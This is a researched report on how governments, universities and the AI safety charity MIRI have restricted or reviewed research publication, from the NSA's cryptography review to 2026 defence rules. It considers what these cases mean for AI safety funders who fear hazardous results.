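The National Security Agency (NSA), set up by a secret presidential memorandum in 1952, intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. It had little competition from published research until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed public-key cryptography. Before then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key that decrypts those messages. The BBC's *Geeks v government* compares this to handing out open padlocks that only you can unlock.

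A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, all then at MIT, found a practical way to do it. A computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knew a feasible way to recover the primes from their product. The public key contains the product, and decrypting a message requires the primes. The inventors offered their report on this system, RSA, to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests (Corrigan-Gibbs, Stanford Magazine, 2014).

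*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, lists three main worries at the NSA. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which the government was slow to replace. Some equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030. Wallerstein also notes that too much secrecy could itself damage national security, because businesses increasingly sent data between computers and needed good encryption to protect it.

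The dispute became public through legal threats. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography papers at its next symposium could break arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out his paper for a while. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but advised him to present his two graduate students' papers for them, because the students were not Stanford employees and the university might have had trouble justifying their legal bills. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

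In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, and told him that he could face two years in prison if he did. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988) reports that the NSA had requested the order. The government withdrew it that June, after the university's chancellor and the press took up his case. In May the Justice Department had advised the White House, in a non-binding memorandum, that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private researchers from disclosing ideas about cryptography. The NSA therefore had little legal power over papers, but it had some influence over grants.

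### The Adleman and Rivest grants

By 1975 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research at universities, was funding work on cryptography. According to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), the NSA tried to stop those grants that year by claiming that only it could legally fund the subject. Wallerstein describes the episode more mildly, as a grantee asking whether the NSA had such a monopoly. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for one.

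In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the NSF, and a programme officer there agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review. The NSF kept the final decision and would not accept a recommendation against funding unless it gave reasons. Wallerstein dates the letter confirming this agreement to November 1980, but Pierce cites one from November 1977. Pierce's date seems more likely because he found the letter reprinted in the record of congressional hearings from 1980.

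Reviewing proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous results. The NSA had approved an earlier NSF application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A safety funder who screened proposals for hazards would probably have the same difficulty, since researchers often do not know what they will find.

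In July and August 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that both men contact the agency about funding instead.

The NSF told Adleman that it would support his work on number theory and chip design but not on cryptography. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983) that Inman then telephoned Adleman to offer him NSA money. The NSF normally let other agencies pay for research that served their missions. But Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results, and he protested. The dispute was on the front page of the *New York Times* by 27 August.

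The NSF had no power to classify anything itself. Under an executive order, however, it had to pass information that might need classification to an agency that did. In November its acting director announced that it would keep funding cryptography, coordinate with the NSA and tighten its reporting requirements. It approved Adleman's proposal on 9 December 1980 with a clause that worked as follows:

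1. Adleman's institution, as the grantee, had to tell the NSF immediately about any material that might require classification.
2. Before publishing such results, it had to give the NSF the option to review them.
3. It then had to wait for a decision, but only if the review finished within 60 days of the NSF's receiving the material.
4. If the government classified the results, the institution had to help secure all related notes and papers.

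The 60-day review is shorter than the 90 days that Stanford now allows a sponsor. But Stanford assumes that the paper will be published afterwards, whereas this review could end with the government classifying the results indefinitely. The NSF expected that to happen only "in very rare instances". Under the clause, people without security clearances also had to guess which results the government would want to keep secret.

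MIT objected to the clause in Rivest's grant. It said that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981, more than nine months after the NSF had approved Adleman's. Wallerstein does not reproduce the new wording, so it is unclear how much the NSF conceded. MIT was able to change the clause because a university negotiates the terms of a grant. The existing practice let the NSA read MIT's papers early, and nothing in Wallerstein's description suggests that MIT needed the NSA's permission to publish them.

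An executive order of April 1982, three years before Directive 189, made grantees responsible for the first judgement on whether their results needed classification.

The White House eventually decided that both agencies would pay for cryptography research, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA started its own unclassified grants programme and had funded four grants by early 1983. Its internal history also claims that Inman got the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that funding agencies often don't have to explain their rejections, so it is hard to tell how much research this influence prevented.

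### How the voluntary review worked

In a speech quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, Inman said the government had too little control over outside cryptography. An internal panel gave him the options of doing nothing, seeking a new law, or trying voluntary arrangements. He seems to have tried for a law first, but the NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF funding. Eight of its nine members came from the academic side, and the other was the NSA's general counsel.

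The group first considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected the idea because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In January 1981 they approved a two-year trial:

1. The NSA would consult the relevant scientific societies, decide which topics it wanted to see and invite authors to send in their manuscripts.
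2. An author who agreed would send the paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would return it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it proposed, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

The appeal committee's members would have top security clearances, so they could hear reasons that the NSA would not give the author. But the committee's decision would bind neither the NSA nor the author, who could still publish if the committee sided with the NSA. Authors and journals could also decline to take part. Binding researchers would have required a contract or a law, and the Justice Department already doubted that the existing export rules could lawfully restrain cryptography papers.

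Researchers had a reason to cooperate, since the NSA made clear during the group's meetings that it might still ask Congress for compulsory review. The scientific societies gave the scheme limited support. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit papers but did not check whether they did.

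By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw national security implications in two, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both. Landau, writing at about the same time, puts the total at 35 and says the NSA suggested "minor changes" to two.

The scheme received 46 submissions in less than two years. The field was publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so this would be at least a fifth of its output, a respectable share for a voluntary scheme. Pierce argues that the scheme had failed, and quotes a 1982 book by the journalist James Bamford saying that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The submission count suggests otherwise, though it is little evidence of whether the most sensitive papers were submitted.

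### Objections from Davida, the NSF's advisers and the agency

Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working codes. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls. He argued that withholding results would hurt the quality of research, that the public needed good encryption more than the NSA needed protection from it, and that the NSA should instead "stay ahead of others".

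The NSF's advisory committee on mathematics and computing also opposed the scheme. According to *A 'threat' to free research*, a June 1981 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, the committee wanted researchers to inform the NSA about their papers without asking for its approval. If the NSA wanted to stop a paper, it would have to go to court. MIT was already doing something similar. The committee also wanted to keep decisions about funding separate from decisions about security, which the NSF had combined when it put a review clause in Adleman's award.

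The NSA was not entirely happy either. It disliked the precedent, and it saw a danger in reviewing papers while journals were already considering them, because the editor and referees would have their own copies by the time it objected. It most feared that a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough, might slip through and seriously damage national security. It expected that risk to grow as more people entered the field.

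That fear exposes the scheme's main weakness. Most papers were harmless, and an author loses little by making minor changes to one. An author with a breakthrough has far more to gain from publishing, and is the person the scheme most needs to persuade. Hellman later admitted that at the height of his dispute with the NSA, he had stopped asking what was right and thought about how much influence he could have. He says he would still have done most of what he did, but the way he had decided troubled him.

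### What became of the scheme

The review continued past its two-year trial. By January 1988 the NSA had received more than 500 papers, roughly 90 a year since 1982. The agency would no longer give exact figures but told Landau that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request. Some computer scientists thought even voluntary submission had a chilling effect. Still, relations between researchers and the agency were much better than they had been around 1980, and the suppression researchers had feared had not happened.

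The government could still impose secrecy through patent law. In July 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. They spent the summer presenting it at universities and conferences. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep it secret and to warn Americans they had told about it that unauthorised disclosure could mean prison. The Defense Department later said that the Army's reviewers had not known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. The NSA's cryptologists followed the field and knew both facts. After American computer scientists and a reporter alerted the NSA, the order was lifted within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked its staff for helping.

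The voluntary system could not stop an author who disagreed. MDWiki's *George Davida* article cites a *New York Times* report from August 1989 titled "Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections". In that report, Davida accused the NSA of having "bullied the academic community".

Accounts differ on how the scheme ended. The National Research Council said in 1996 that it was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for few changes and that there appeared to be no long-term chilling effect. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Perhaps nobody formally ended it, and authors gradually stopped sending papers. The NSA's priorities were changing by the mid-1990s, when it began actively helping to secure private communications in the United States, as *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications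 Infrastructure* (2015) describes.

Inman also came to think the harm had been smaller than he had feared, because people outside government were slow to use the new codes. The NSA had overestimated how fast people would adopt them, even though it knew more about codes than anyone else. In 2014 Inman said that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies and the government.

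### Whether the scheme would work for AI safety

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement, because three features of cryptography made it workable. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewer was technically competent and used cryptography in its own work. And few papers would interfere with the reviewer's mission.

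AI safety is too big to meet the first condition. No agreed count of its researchers exists, but even a narrow definition would include hundreds of people at companies, non-profits and universities in several countries. They do not all know each other, so a reviewer could not rely on personal ties to persuade them to take part. The cryptography review handled more than 500 papers, but the NSA could recognise a cryptography paper. An insight that makes AI systems more dangerous could appear in a paper that nobody would call safety research. AI researchers also often post their papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, so a review that started at submission would often be too late. Researchers would have to send the reviewer a draft before posting it, which the cryptographers never agreed to do.

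Part of the second condition is easier to meet. The companies that build the most capable AI models have the expertise, and they can test whether a published method would work on their own systems. But a company has a commercial interest in suppressing unflattering results, as Boots did. A government body could review papers without that conflict if it hired enough specialists and kept up with the field well enough to avoid the Army's mistake. Either kind of reviewer would have an advantage over the NSA, which often could not explain its objections without revealing secrets about codes. They could usually point to the dangerous passage in an AI paper and discuss it with the author.

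Whether AI safety meets the third condition depends on the hazard. Papers that reveal a weakness in a current model may be fairly common, but delaying publication briefly is often enough. Papers that speed up AI development in general are harder to identify. The NSA could ask whether a paper would help a foreign government protect its messages or read American ones. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether an explanation of how a model works would also help someone build a more powerful one.

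Voluntary review appeals to universities because it need not appear in the grant. A foundation could pay for open research and suggest that the professor show hazardous drafts to an outside expert, whose advice she could ignore. The university would keep its right to publish and, in the United States, probably the fundamental research exclusion. But if she were not free to refuse, the advice would become the sort of unwritten restriction that MIT's faculty committee warned about in 2002.

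## Publication restrictions in US research contracts since 2001

The cryptography dispute involved one agency and a few dozen researchers, but by the early 2000s ordinary contract offices at American universities were facing demands for control over unclassified research. In spring 2001 universities began reporting an increase in such demands to the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), a university association that deals with the rules attached to federal research money. That November the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, reaffirmed Directive 189, under which agencies should either classify fundamental research or leave it unrestricted. The universities therefore believed that the new demands contradicted the government's own policy.

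The associations counted sponsors' demands for control in 2003–04 and again in 2007–08, and recorded how each university responded. Their figures cover almost only federal funding, but they show how universities behave in practice, which cannot be learned from written policies.

### The defence disclosure clause

The most common demand was clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Department's contracting rules, known to administrators as the 7000 clause. Hardy and McKeown (2008), in *Troublesome Clauses*, a presentation for COGR, called it "dreaded". In its December 1991 wording, it worked like this:

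1. The contractor could not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation.
2. The only exceptions were information that was already public and information that the government's contracting officer had approved for release in writing.
3. The contractor had to request approval at least 45 days before the planned release and explain what it wanted to release, in what medium and why.
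4. The contractor had to put a similar requirement in every subcontract, and subcontractors had to send their requests through the main contractor.

The 45 days were a minimum notice period. The clause set no deadline for the officer's answer and did not limit the grounds for refusal, so a professor whose officer never replied could not publish. It also covered conference talks and thesis chapters as much as technical reports. (The department later added an exemption for work that a contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.)

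Because of the fourth rule, most universities received the clause from a company that had won a defence contract and hired them for part of the work. These subcontracts accounted for 31 of the 47 uses in the first survey. Universities often found the clause in contracts where the department's own instructions did not require it.

### What 20 universities did

The first survey is the AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, delivered to the White House in April 2004. Twenty universities took part, including Stanford, MIT and Michigan. Between August 2003 and February 2004, they filled in a web form whenever they met a restrictive clause and updated it as negotiations went on. They reported 180 clauses. The task force analysed 138, of which 105 restricted publication and most of the others restricted the participation of foreign nationals.

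The same 20 universities took part in the second survey, which covered the last six months of 2007. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) reports 180 relevant clauses, 91 of them on publication. The outcomes of the two surveys were similar:

| Outcome | All clauses, 2003–04 | All clauses, 2007–08 | 7000 clause, 2003–04 | 7000 clause, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as written | 40 | 38 | 18 | 11 |
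| Renegotiated | 60 | 84 | 19 | 20 |
| Award rejected | 15 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Still pending | 23 | 42 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 138 | 180 | 47 | 44 |

Universities bargained much more often than they refused. Excluding pending cases, they renegotiated 52 per cent of the clauses in the first survey and 61 per cent in the second, and rejected the award in 13 and 12 per cent of cases. They accepted clauses as written more than twice as often as they rejected awards.

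To illustrate a typical renegotiation, the task force describes a professor of remote sensing whose defence contract contains the 7000 clause. If her university accepted the clause, the work would lose the fundamental research exclusion, and she would need a State Department licence before showing her data to a foreign student. Some universities had persuaded sponsors to delete the clause, usually in return for a 30-day period in which the sponsor could read the manuscript and comment but not veto publication. The task force recommends that any such review end on a fixed date and cover only specified kinds of material. A government reviewer should look only for classified information, and a company only for patentable results and its own confidential information.

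The second limit would be a problem for a foundation worried about misuse, because a dangerous method the professor discovered herself would be neither classified nor the foundation's property.

### The cost of bargaining

Negotiations were slow. In the first survey, the universities recorded how long 74 of them took. They settled 19 within a month, but 22 took more than three months. Some students could not be hired in the meantime, and others faced delays to their theses.

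In one case, a university told its industrial partner before they won the award that it could not accept restrictions on publication or on the use of foreign nationals. The Defense Department's award to the company included both restrictions, and the company passed them on to the university. The two partners spent seven months agreeing on a replacement for the 7000 clause. The department then told the company that no foreign nationals could work on the programme, although both partners had thought that question was settled. The subcontract was worth millions of dollars, and the company needed the university's work to fulfil its own contract. When the task force wrote its report, the university seemed likely to withdraw.

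Negotiations often succeeded only after the university went beyond the agency's contract staff to the programme officials who wanted the research. This should be easier with a foundation, where the person who wants the research often also has a say in the terms.

### Why some universities accepted the clause

Nineteen of the 20 universities in the first survey had a formal policy against publication restrictions. Yet four of the 20 accepted the 7000 clause as written, so at least three must have made exceptions to their own policies. They told the task force they had done so reluctantly, after long negotiations and without setting a precedent. In some cases they had judged that the research was valuable and the clause was unlikely to harm students or faculty.

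The acceptances were also concentrated in a few universities. Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 in the first survey, and three accounted for all 11 in the second. Each of those three had secure facilities and rules that permitted restricted work under a technology control plan, which sets out how a project will keep controlled information from people who are not allowed to see it. A university that already had locked rooms and staff to manage them could accept at little extra cost. A confidential safety project may therefore have a better chance at a campus with such facilities than at one with a sympathetic professor.

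Universities also disagreed about what the clauses meant. COGR and AAU found that one university would accept wording as "livable" while another in similar circumstances would turn down the award. Some of this disagreement came from misunderstanding, and some from differences in state law and campus policy. For example, the University of California's rules against discrimination by citizenship made restrictions on foreign nationals harder to accept there than at some other universities. A funder refused by one university could therefore reasonably try another.

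The figures probably understate both acceptance and refusal. COGR and AAU suspected that universities did not always report clauses they found acceptable, and a university that decided not to compete for restricted money would have had no award to reject. The surveys also counted clauses rather than projects. Some clauses recorded as "renegotiated" still limited access, and the universities concerned often needed a technology control plan.

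### Grants and reviews without a veto

In the first survey, nearly all the restrictions were in contracts, under which the government buys research for its own use. By 2007, they had also appeared in eight grants and seven cooperative agreements, which resemble grants. COGR and AAU thought this particularly questionable because the law reserves these awards for activities that recipients propose and that serve a public purpose.

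Some of the newer terms let an agency object to a paper but not forbid its publication. One such term gave the government up to 60 days to read a manuscript and submit objections. Many universities disliked even this, because they might feel compelled to comply to protect their future funding. A foundation that offers purely advisory safety reviews raises the same worry, since a professor who hopes it will renew her grant will be reluctant to ignore its advice. The foundation could reduce this pressure by sending drafts to an outside expert and agreeing not to learn whether the professor followed the expert's advice.

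A State Department grant had the closest thing in either survey to an information-hazard clause. The grant's terms stated that releasing preliminary findings could lead people to false conclusions and so threaten public health or safety. The university had to give 45 days' written notice before releasing findings that might harm the public or the agency, and could go ahead if the grants officer did not object in that time.

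The university got the clause changed. COGR and AAU noted that the clause was nearly identical to Department of Health and Human Services wording that a federal court had found unconstitutional in 1991, in a case brought by Stanford. That argument works against a federal agency but probably not against a private foundation, because the First Amendment restrains the government.

### How far the surveys apply to private safety grants

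Neither survey shows how often universities refuse confidential safety grants from philanthropists. The first excluded foundations, and companies spending their own money, from its detailed analysis because these sponsors' restrictions did not contradict Directive 189. The universities had reported only five restrictions from such companies, three of which affected publication. The second survey covered only federal money, whether received directly or through another organization.

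Universities might also have less success negotiating with a foundation than with federal agencies. Many of the federal clauses seem to have been included out of habit or caution. COGR and AAU describe a constantly changing contract workforce, some of whom inserted restrictions to protect themselves, whether or not the restrictions were appropriate. An official who has copied a clause from a template can drop it without losing anything she wanted. A foundation that asks for secrecy because it fears a dangerous result has a reason to insist, and the university cannot cite a presidential directive requiring it to stop.

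A foundation, however, can write its own terms and has no chain of contractors to consult. If it would accept a 90-day delay, it could probably reach an agreement faster than the Defense Department did.

### Defence policy from 2008 to 2026

The Defense Department formally accepted much of the universities' case in June 2008, when its head of acquisition, John Young, instructed officials not to restrict publication or foreign participation in fundamental research except in rare cases approved by senior leaders. But universities later told Congress's auditor, the GAO, that defence officials misunderstood the term "fundamental research". The department acknowledged that some officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently and that it had not fully fixed the problem.

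The department reaffirmed Directive 189 in guidance cleared for release on 2 August 2025. According to COGR (2025), officials should presume that projects funded from the basic research budget are fundamental, as are applied research projects carried out on campus, unless the work needs controls. They should avoid publication reviews for such work unless a law or regulation explicitly requires them. In projects with several partners, they should avoid inappropriate restrictions on the fundamental research. This addresses the old problem of companies passing restrictive clauses down to universities.

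COGR considered the timing important because of new rules on controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. From November 2025, defence contracts could require anyone handling this information to meet a cybersecurity standard. COGR feared that such rules could make it harder to distinguish open research from controlled research. If officials apply the guidance consistently, a campus AI safety project funded by the department should normally be free to publish.

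In January 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, announced further measures on fundamental research. Its announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, presented them as protection against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. AIP's science policy newsletter, *The Week of Jan 12, 2026*, reported tighter limits on work with certain foreign entities and more annual security reviews.

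Under the Department of War's (2026) updated guide for reviewing proposals, officials may not fund fundamental research conducted with institutions on a set of government lists. They must also check whether leading researchers have taken money from countries of concern, such as China, or joined certain foreign recruitment programmes in the past five years. If a researcher has recently written a paper with somebody at a listed institution, the department requires measures to reduce the risk but should not reject the proposal for that reason alone.

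The guide keeps Directive 189's definition of fundamental research. Its controls apply to partners, funding, patents and affiliations rather than to publishing results. A safety researcher with a Chinese co-author might therefore find it harder to get a defence grant, but the guide would give the department no new power to block her paper.

### More restricted projects at Minnesota

The University of Minnesota, one of the 20 universities in the surveys, has been approving more restricted research. It approved at most one restricted project a year from 2010 to 2019 and has averaged about five a year since 2020, according to public data obtained by its student newspaper, the Minnesota Daily. That is still a small number for a large research university, and one campus cannot establish a national trend. An internal presentation attributed the increase to researchers' own interests and to growing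 federal restrictions on publication and foreign participation.

Minnesota relaxed its procedure in July 2025. Previously a subcommittee of the university senate reviewed every request for an exception to the openness policy, and the vice president for research made the final decision. Now there are three tiers:

- An associate vice president can approve low-risk projects, including those that exclude people from countries of concern.
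- The vice president can approve medium-risk projects, which may exclude anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident.
- High-risk projects, which prohibit publication or all foreign participation, still need a full committee review.

The new procedure would therefore do little for a foundation that wanted to prohibit publication, since its grant would still go to the committee. The university would also have to find that the project served a compelling public interest. That test suits a safety funder better than a company protecting trade secrets, but the committee would need to understand the hazard. A 2023 task force planning a national security institute at Minnesota worried that reviewers might lack the technical knowledge to judge restricted defence work, and the same could easily be true of AI research.

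The task force also acknowledged that restricted research could limit what graduate students write in their theses and put foreign students at a disadvantage in finding supervisors and jobs. Perry Leo, who heads the aerospace engineering department, told the Minnesota Daily that he values defence funding but wants his doctoral students to publish openly and present their theses in public.

Richard McGehee, a mathematics professor, opposes all secret research on campus. In 1990, as head of his department, he refused to sign a proposal for a joint centre with the US Army that he believed broke the university's ban on secret research. University policy required his signature, but by his account, officials held an emergency meeting and changed the policy so that they no longer needed it.

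### The May 2026 proposal on federal grants

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed changes to the rules for federal grants (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). The law firm Akin Gump says the changes would significantly revise the existing guidance, which also governs cooperative agreements (*Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes*, 2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), lists the changes to merit review, termination and foreign collaboration among those with the largest consequences for universities.

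AABB's *OMB Proposes Major Changes to Federal Grant-making Rules* (2026), a summary from an association for blood banks and related medicine, reports that the proposal would limit the use of federal money for publication costs. This differs from a publication restriction, because a researcher could still pay a journal's fee from other funds or publish somewhere that charges no fee.

The proposed termination powers could matter more. According to AABB, agencies would gain wider authority to suspend or end a discretionary grant, including when they decide that it no longer fits their priorities or the national interest. Senior political appointees would review proposals before final funding decisions, and peer reviewers' recommendations would be advisory. An agency with these powers could discourage a paper without a veto clause, since a researcher might withhold it for fear of losing the rest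 of her grant.

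## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent charity in Berkeley, California, restricted its own results, unlike the agencies and companies in the earlier cases, which wanted to restrict other people's. MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no research organisation had previously gone so far in withholding potentially dangerous AI work.

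The policy mainly covered a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Engineers usually train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in many small steps to improve its answers. The resulting systems are capable but hard to understand. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that would be as widely usable but easier to inspect and align. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

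Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without "accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he was puzzled by what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but by twenty he had learned the concepts mathematicians developed to make sense of infinity. He thought he was still partly confused about words like "optimisation".

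### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI's first concern was that its work might speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can across most subjects. Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't rule this out. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer instead of a single rounded number, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were similar, it should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. An alignment insight like that might help somebody build a more powerful system years later.

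MIRI could not predict which kind of insight it would find, so it wanted the option of "potentially very long delays". Soares conceded that the danger would be smaller if AGI was already close, because other developers would have little time to use MIRI's ideas. But his colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Many at MIRI had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose dangers they had not yet worked through. MIRI therefore tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process and general agreement. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there, though these are self-reports rather than measurements of what the sessions produced. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new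 research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to the announcement, David Manheim wrote that separating what they think about from what they discuss has real drawbacks for biosecurity researchers too.

Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety later, before sharing it outside MIRI. MIRI said this helped even when the original fear turned out to be "paranoid or silly". This argument for secrecy would hold even if none of the results were dangerous. A university that allows delays for patents or repairs has no similar category for results that researchers keep private to think better.

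Finally, publishing takes time. Soares compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. He thought few people would benefit from reading MIRI's equivalent of the notebooks. Machine learning researchers were not using MIRI's earlier theories, and people who had read its papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He also knew of no academic venue in AI for results whose main value was making their authors less confused.

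That is a better explanation for MIRI writing fewer papers than for its keeping rough notes private. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Bensinger's post, suggested that MIRI put its rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would study them anyway. He was thinking of students who might join MIRI in five years and could prepare by reading its current work.

### Exceptions and published work

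MIRI had checked its work for hazards before 2018. Board member Anna Salamon recalled that before releasing logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure it was not dangerous. The 2018 policy made nondisclosure the default, so MIRI now needed a reason to release a result.

Researchers could still negotiate to keep their work public. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019) that he and MIRI had agreed his research would be public by default. He would look for possible harms before publishing but would try to publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk. He wanted to keep collaborating with people at other organisations, which would have been difficult if he could not tell them what he was doing.

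A commenter on Hubinger's post thought such exceptions fitted the policy's purpose. The commenter argued that if all the researchers on a programme believed it should obviously be public, it should be made public without much bureaucracy, because the policy was meant to remove pressure to decide too early, not to override researchers' considered conclusions. The commenter also warned that the incentives in machine learning favour publication, so people will often decide on too little evidence that their work is "obviously safe".

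MIRI continued to publish a fair amount. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames among the most interesting of this work. Cartesian frames describe an agent mathematically without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The update also highlights Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper in a logic journal, and Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, wrote one with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But MIRI cautioned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Most of its other programmes were also nondisclosed by default, so outsiders could not judge the institute from its papers.

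### What outsiders lost, and how MIRI replied

MIRI expected the policy to cause substantial problems. The policy would make it harder to recruit people, help researchers elsewhere, get feedback on its own work and raise money, and keeping secrets would itself take effort. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment. It already helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, where it could meet possible employees without first showing them its results. It was not very worried about being less useful to other researchers. It said it would probably face the remaining problems in full.

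The lost feedback matters most for the quality of the research. Another commenter on Bensinger's post, John Maxwell, argued for several independent safety teams because one team might overlook a fatal flaw that another would notice. Secrecy makes the second team less likely to notice the flaw, since it cannot examine the first team's work. However, publication would not have guaranteed serious outside review. A donor's guide, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, described MIRI's work as abstract, technical and hard to judge independently. Few people outside MIRI could have assessed it even with full access, although those few might have been valuable critics.

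Other researchers could not build on results they had not seen, and they might waste time rediscovering them. One reader, posting as TurnTrout, hoped to write a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does and feared duplicating insights that MIRI already had. He still understood why MIRI had chosen secrecy and thought it might be beneficial. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building up the field but sensible for an institute that cared only about its own research progress.

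MIRI replied that many people were already trying to build the field, while few were working directly on the central problems. It admitted that the policy would harm collaboration with the few outsiders who shared its interests, and invited them to get in touch or consider joining. That offer was of limited use to a doctoral student elsewhere, who would have had to be in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting.

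Secrecy did less damage to the careers of MIRI's staff while they stayed there. MIRI could read their unpublished work and did not require a doctorate or previous research experience. Secrecy would become a problem later, if someone applied for a university post with three years of results that the hiring committee could not see. Abram Demski, one of MIRI's better-known researchers, still believed that some work should be highly secretive when he left in 2024, but he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that his time there had left him somewhat burned out on secrecy.

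Donors kept funding MIRI, although they had to take more of its work on trust. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, gave MIRI $4.38 million, almost 60 per cent of the roughly $7.4 million MIRI expected to spend that year.

Some potential donors remained dissatisfied. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of recent outputs and budgets. If a project was too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested, MIRI could at least disclose its type, the hours worked and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason it published no exhaustive list. The employee said MIRI wanted the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific product should give it less money. The answer was candid, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which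 omissions are due to hazards and which to an organisation's preferences.

### Which parts a university could have hosted

Most of the university rules described earlier would not have applied to MIRI's decision, because they limit what a sponsor can demand, and MIRI presented the policy as its own choice. A university could have hosted mathematical work such as Garrabrant's, and also Hubinger's research, since he meant to publish most of it.

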